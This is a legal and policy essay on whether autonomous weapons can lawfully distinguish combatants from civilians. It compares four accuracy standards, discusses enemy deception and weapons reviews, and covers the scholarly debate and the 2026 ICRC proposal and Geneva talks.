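No treaty sets a maximum error rate for a weapon. If software mistakes one civilian bus in 500 for a troop carrier, its developers have no legal limit to compare that rate with. Lawyers and philosophers use at least four standards of accuracy, often without saying which one they mean, and a weapon can meet one standard and fail another.

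### Four candidate standards

The strictest standard allows no errors. Hardly anyone defends it openly, because no rifleman could meet it. It fits the wording of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants "at all times" and makes no exception for honest mistakes. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything *feasible* to verify a target, a qualifier that would be pointless if the law demanded certainty.

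Most military lawyers ask instead whether a reasonable commander would have attacked on the information available at the time. This standard comes largely from case law. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue his retreating army. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), US Army lawyers draw from the case the rule that people should be judged on the information reasonably available when they decided, whatever turned out to be true.

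In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated a more objective test when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The Galić judgment forbids attacking a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. The judges listed age, sex, clothing and activity among the factors to consider, and the last two are among the easiest cues to fake.

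It isn't obvious whose information counts when judging an attack by an autonomous weapon. Suppose a munition's camera records a soldier's raised hands, but its software has no category for surrender. The commander who launched it an hour earlier never saw the image. If only the commander's knowledge of the scene matters, an army can reduce its obligations by buying weapons that send back less information. A better test is what the commander should have known, before launching the weapon, about what it couldn't recognize.

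A third possibility is human parity, which requires the weapon to identify targets at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. The Protocol contains no such comparison. The nearest legal basis is the duty in Article 57 to choose, among the feasible means of attack, one that minimises harm to civilians. Under that duty, an army may have to use either the machine or the available soldiers, whichever would harm civilians less. Parity can be a low standard, though, because in some situations soldiers often shoot the wrong people.

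The last standard counts only accuracy measured while a team tries the deceptions an enemy could foreseeably use. No court has applied it, but it follows naturally from the reasonable-commander test. A commander who knows that the enemy buys inflatable tanks can't reasonably rely on a trial that included none. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already requires tests to show that the weapons work as intended against "adaptive adversaries". But testing under deception produces only an error rate, and somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

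### How much doubt bars an attack

Read literally, Article 50(1) bars an attack whenever there is any doubt about whether a person is a civilian. Some armies read it more loosely. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

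Until recently the United States rejected the presumption altogether. In its 2015 law of war manual, it asserted that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to the commentary on the amendments in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Another post in the series quotes the manual to show that the United States was concerned a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians. The reasoning is presumably that fighters gain more from posing as civilians when attackers have to give them the benefit of the doubt. This resembles the compliance paradox, in which people who fake a protective sign benefit when attackers reliably respect it.

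The Pentagon reversed part of this position in its 2023 manual revision. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. But the manual lets them attack "even if they have some doubt", as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series notes in its post on uncertainty. They must decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

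The two passages are compatible if the presumption is only a starting point. A commander who knows nothing about a person must then hold fire, while one with real evidence may attack despite some doubt. The change may therefore matter less than it seems. According to an Army legal deskbook cited in a Lawfare article, the United States applies one good-faith test to all targets and no binding presumption to objects.

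The 2023 text still appears to be in force, but practice has moved away from it. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon gutted its civilian-protection programme, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. A rule that depends on good faith and feasible checks protects fewer people when there are fewer staff to carry out those checks.

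None of these texts gives a numerical threshold, but the software needs one. In the town with coloured armbands, where a fifth of the fighters faked them, anyone without an armband had a 64% chance of being a fighter. The remaining 36% chance that the person is a civilian clearly counts as doubt on a literal reading of Article 50(1), and probably under the British wording too. Under the US manual, a commander could argue that the missing armband "indicates" a fighter, but a reasonable commander would surely look for more evidence first.

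Once confidence that a target is a combatant reaches 95% or 99%, the legal texts no longer make clear whether an attack is allowed. A soldier can leave the required confidence vague, but engineers who set a firing threshold have to pick a figure, and whoever approves it decides how much doubt the army will tolerate. That person also has to ask how the system's confidence is estimated, because a 99% estimate that assumes nobody fakes the cue no longer holds once somebody does.

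### What a weapons review would have to test

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States also reviews its weapons, as a matter of policy. States don't have to publish the results of these reviews, and outsiders rarely see them.

When reviewers assess a weapon for distinction, they mainly ask whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, as Article 51(4) requires. They can measure how far artillery shells land from the aiming point, and most enemy actions won't change that distance. The equivalent measure for an autonomous weapon is how often it selects the wrong target, which an enemy can change by disguising objects with tarpaulins or paint.

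Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers should consider a weapon's expected use, not every way that someone might misuse it. Camouflage and decoys are a normal part of war, so expected use includes facing them, and enemy deception is not too speculative to test.

A useful review would therefore include several things that ordinary accuracy tests leave out:

- Attempts to make protected people and vehicles trigger the weapon.
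- Cheap tricks such as dummies, repainted trucks and borrowed transponders, which an enemy is likely to try before it computes an adversarial example.
- People who raise their hands after the weapon has selected them.
- Jammed links, false satellite positions and sensors that disagree.
- Attempts to hide a red cross or a crowd of bystanders from the software.

The results also go out of date. Suppose a review takes six months and the enemy introduces a new kind of decoy every six weeks. By the time the lawyers sign the approval, the enemy will have about four kinds of decoy that nobody has tested the weapon against. One solution is to approve the weapon only for stated conditions, require units to report new tricks, and suspend its use against the affected type of target until testers have tried the trick on it.

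Software updates require more testing. If engineers retrain a network to ignore a new decoy, it may become worse at telling buses from troop carriers, so testers need to repeat the old tests as well as add one for the decoy. Armies will find this slow and may want to treat updates as routine maintenance, which is reasonable for a change to the battery monitor but hard to justify for one that affects whom the weapon attacks.

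### Whether machines can perceive and judge

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller summarise three objections from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons. Sharkey argued in 2012 that sensors might show that something was a human but not much more. He also argued that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code, and that machines lack the common sense and battlefield awareness needed to tell combatants from civilians.

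The objection about sensors is weaker than it used to be, because software can now recognize weapons, gestures, items of clothing and known faces, at least in good conditions. But better perception doesn't defeat a disguise. If a fighter dresses as a doctor, even a perfect camera would only show the white coat more clearly.

The legal definition of a civilian is still a serious problem. The Protocol defines civilians by what they are not, mainly members of armed forces, so a camera has nothing to measure. Sharkey's doubt about common sense is harder to assess today. Current AI models can discuss what is probably happening in a picture, a task he thought was likely to be computationally intractable. But printed signs have misled such models on drones, and reasoning cannot supply a fact missing from both the sensor data and the briefing, such as who employs a watchman.

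The legal scholar Elliot Winter divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement. In the raid on the Ibn Sina hospital, observation would mean detecting the people in the corridor, and recognition would mean identifying their coats and rifles. Judgement would mean working out whether they were raiders or doctors with an armed guard. Trabucco and Heller say machines are clearly strong at observation and improving fast at recognition, but they accept Winter's view that machines are worse than people at judgement.

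This division also helps sort deceptions. An insulated coat interferes with observation, a printed patch with recognition, and a disguise with judgement.

Joshua Hughes is more restrictive in a 2020 chapter on target recognition by deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition. He concludes that armies could lawfully use such software to select targets only in very narrow circumstances. The networks don't understand context, and people can't readily trace how they reach a result, so a system may appear to work when it doesn't. He adds that this makes it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to fulfil their legal duties.

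Good test results are a reasonable substitute for understanding how a network works when nobody is trying to deceive it, just as commanders rely on pilots without knowing how their brains recognise a tank. But a network that has learned to recognise tanks mainly by their tracks in the sand may pass every ordinary test, and an enemy who notices can drag a harrow behind a civilian tractor so that the network mistakes it for a tank. Deception strengthens Hughes's argument more than the other sceptical arguments, although better tools for inspecting networks would weaken that argument.

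### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Trabucco and Heller object that participants in the debate examine the limits of machines in detail and mostly ignore those of soldiers. They want researchers to break each legal duty into the mental steps it requires, measure soldiers and machines on every step, and identify the situations in which each does better.

In one of their examples, a group of women and girls in Afghanistan were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where American troops had been attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the group for men because nobody was wearing a headscarf, but the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

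Broader figures also suggest that people often misidentify targets. Friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradleys and Abrams tanks that the Americans lost. Trabucco and Heller also cite a finding that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. That figure almost certainly doesn't cover the whole war, because insurgent bombs killed so many civilians, but it would be high even for one side's attacks. In laboratory experiments, people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

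A machine doesn't get tired, frightened or distracted by a shouting commander. But it can misidentify something as an enemy because its target profile is too broad, as Patriot's missile profile was. Trabucco and Heller are therefore too generous when they say a machine won't assume it is looking at an enemy merely because it expects to find one.

Nobody was trying to deceive the soldiers in the sickle case. On deception, Trabucco and Heller quote Armin Krishnan's warning that insurgents could trick robots by concealing their weapons. They endorse a reply by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher that weaker forces have feigned protected status against human-operated weapons for centuries. They consider it an empirical question whether people are better than machines at detecting this.

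They are right about that, and people don't have an obvious advantage. Volunteers have done little or no better than chance at spotting artificial faces. But a fair comparison of people and machines has to include tricks designed to fool each of them. If the test contains only disguises that fool people, the machine may do well, and the enemy will then use a pattern that fools the machine. Average error rates can also hide the risk that identical munitions all make the same mistake.

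Human parity therefore remains a workable standard when the enemy uses deception, but only if testers let the team playing the enemy study the machine first. An ordinary accuracy test comparing soldiers with software would not show whether the machine meets that standard.

Trabucco and Heller also suggest a simple fix for situations that machines can't handle, borrowed from the lawyer Marco Sassòli, which is to let weapons select only categories that are "without question, targetable". They think this would essentially guarantee compliance. It does help a great deal, but it falls short of a guarantee because some things look targetable when they aren't, such as a fake radar on the roof of an apartment block or a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

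### Whether critics misread the law

Wood goes further than Trabucco and Heller and argues that the usual objection misunderstands the law, because the principle of distinction applies to the people who carry out attacks. A bomb can't tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody calls bombs illegal for that reason. For Wood, the question is whether a commander may use a particular weapon, given its known faults, for a particular mission.

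Wood illustrates the point with an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and a busy office building stands next door. He assumes that the military value of the target would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The commander can drop a guided bomb that kills everyone in the headquarters, or send in an armed autonomous quadcopter that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably kill three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

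Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone and must choose it over the bomb unless there are other military reasons to keep the drone. One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out one by one. Wood replies that a drone makes no choices in the legal sense, and that only the commander is attacking, with the headquarters as the target.

The comparison of deaths is persuasive, but if a drone leaves the headquarters standing and shoots the people inside, it is less clear that the headquarters is the target. The ICRC also says the attack begins when the weapon is activated, but it concludes that the commander must satisfy the rules for every strike that follows. So the disagreement is about whether the rules apply to the mission as a whole or to each person the weapon selects.

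Wood's estimate of three to five deaths depends on how the people inside dress and behave. If the officers learn how the drone identifies targets, they can change into cleaners' overalls, and the drone won't attack them. If they make the civilian staff wear army jackets, it may kill all ten. Even then it kills no more civilians than the bomb would have, because it can't leave the building. Wood's conclusion holds despite the deception because the walls limit the damage when the software is wrong, but a drone used on a street would have no such limit.

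For other missions, Wood asks whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and he accepts that commanders may use a less predictable weapon less often. The test is sensible, but he discusses deception only in a footnote on feigned surrender, even though deception makes a weapon's errors hard to predict. A commander may know that the software confuses mops with rifles, but can't know what new ways to fool it the enemy has recently found.

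Wood is also too confident about missile defences, which he says target objects that can by definition only be hostile. An enemy missile is always hostile, but a system or its crew can mistake a friendly aircraft for one, as happened with the Tornado and the Super Hornets.

Wood's argument is less vulnerable to faking when it concerns surrender. The Protocol protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to judge whether the soldier is sincere. Wood notes that South Korean sentry guns can reportedly demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. A weapon that spared everyone who made those signs would sometimes spare a soldier who was faking, and the army that sent the weapon would bear the consequences. But the law requires sparing them anyway, and soldiers who fake surrender lose protection when they resume fighting.

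Wounded soldiers are a harder case. Wood argues that the phrase "should be recognized" in Article 41 depends on what the attacker can see, so the pilot of a fast jet has a weaker duty to recognise the wounded than an infantryman standing in the trench. Applied to machines, this standard could reward armies for using poor sensors. Wood partly addresses this by adding that a weapon's limits restrict where an army may use it and are no excuse afterwards. He also notes that Article 40 forbids an army to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. A weapon that can't recognise the wounded might therefore be lawful only for single strikes, so that it couldn't go on to kill the people it had injured.

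For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood proposes treating everyone as a civilian until they take part in the fighting. The autonomous weapon would check whether a person is armed and whether they are aiming at friendly troops or at people protected from attack. Hiding a rifle gains a fighter little under this rule, since they must take it out to use it. The fighter still gets the first shot, but an army can accept that more easily if the shot hits a drone.

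The rule still fails for the armed guard at the warehouse. If he points his rifle at a civilian thief, he meets both of Wood's criteria even though he is not taking part in the war.

### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva conference

The ICRC agrees with Wood that some autonomous weapons can be lawful, and the ICRC (2026) stressed in August that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". It wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, as well as anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people directly. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Al-Monitor (2026) that these two categories carry the greatest risk of violations. The treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all other autonomous weapons.

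To know whether someone is hors de combat or directly taking part in hostilities, an attacker must judge conduct, intention and causation in the circumstances of a specific attack. The legal case against autonomous anti-personnel weapons rests on this requirement, and the ICRC holds that people have to make those judgements. In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert also makes an ethical case against such weapons, saying they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

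Deception strengthens the legal case for a ban, because the cues that identify people are the easiest to fake. It doesn't affect the ethical case, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines ever comply with the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean accepting more deaths so that humans do the killing. They also doubt that the main military powers would join, and note that most big producers and users of landmines stayed out of the treaty banning them. The first reply depends on evidence of better compliance, which nobody has yet produced for targeting people in towns. The second is a good reason to expect little from a treaty, but it doesn't show that the weapons are lawful.

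The ban on unpredictable weapons raises a different problem, because a weapon may behave predictably in trials and unpredictably once an enemy starts altering what its sensors detect. If the treaty counted such a weapon as unpredictable, it could outlaw almost any weapon that relies on a camera. Otherwise, it would leave out one of the main reasons users can't foresee what their weapons will do.

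States came close to discussing such questions in treaty negotiations in November 2026. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the review conference of the UN weapons convention in Geneva. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swiss report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

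Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The United States had also opposed a specific mandate for a binding treaty.

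States now have until 2028 to develop the instrument. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The deleted words matter for identification because a ban on anti-personnel weapons would be a prohibition and limits on targets would be restrictions. Both could return during the talks, but a single state can block them. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for the anti-personnel ban.

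### Three settings

The four standards give different answers in different places. The table assumes a competent army, working equipment and an enemy who uses deception.

| Standard | Missile defence at sea | Tanks in open desert | People in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Reasonable commander | Met if friendly and civilian aircraft are accounted for | Met if the area is freshly checked and the time short | Generally not met |
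| Human parity | Plausible, since people have only seconds | Plausible | Unproven |
| Tested under foreseeable deception | Achievable for known decoys | Achievable for known decoys, weak on surrender | Far from achieved |

At sea, an enemy gains little by imitating a missile, because the ship only wastes an interceptor. It could gain more by firing missiles from beneath an airliner's route, or by transmitting a false code that the ship attributes to the airliner. A reasonable commander would therefore switch on automatic fire only during an attack and after checking the civilian traffic and the IFF equipment. The *Gettysburg*'s crew, who wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, would have failed this standard with or without an autonomous weapon.

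The commander can accept more doubt here than elsewhere, because wrongly holding fire could sink a ship with hundreds of people on board. But the people on the airliner have accepted no such risk. Accepting more doubt is justified only while a missile really is on its way.

In the desert, an attacker fooled by a decoy usually wastes a munition and harms nobody. Human performance is also a modest benchmark. In 1991, an American helicopter crew destroyed two American vehicles in the desert because of a misread coordinate. However, Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons that detect vehicles by engine noise or ground vibrations could attack construction or farm machinery. An enemy could exploit that by routing bulldozers past a camp of displaced families, so a commander should want a weapon that also checks the vehicle's shape.

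The main weakness is in dealing with tank crews who surrender. After the first tank explodes, other crews may well climb out and run, and a reasonable commander should foresee this. Sending one munition at a time, with a pause to look before the next, would protect them better than launching ten together. A weapon that can't break off its attack would still fail a deception test that included real surrenders among the false ones.

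In a town, an autonomous weapon faces nearly every difficulty at once. Civilians outnumber fighters, both may carry rifles, and either can change clothes. The presumption of civilian status applies fully, and no wall confines the weapon's mistakes to a lawful target. The best case for using one is against a person its sensors have just detected firing at troops. Even then, the commander would have to know that the software can tell that person from a guard shooting at a thief, or from a neighbour who picks up the rifle after the fighter drops it and runs.

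To show that an autonomous weapon can identify lawful targets in a town as well as soldiers can, an army would have to test both in the same streets, with actors playing residents, wounded fighters and impostors, and let the impostors practise against both. No published trial seems to have done this, so if an army deployed such a weapon now, the first such test would be on real residents.
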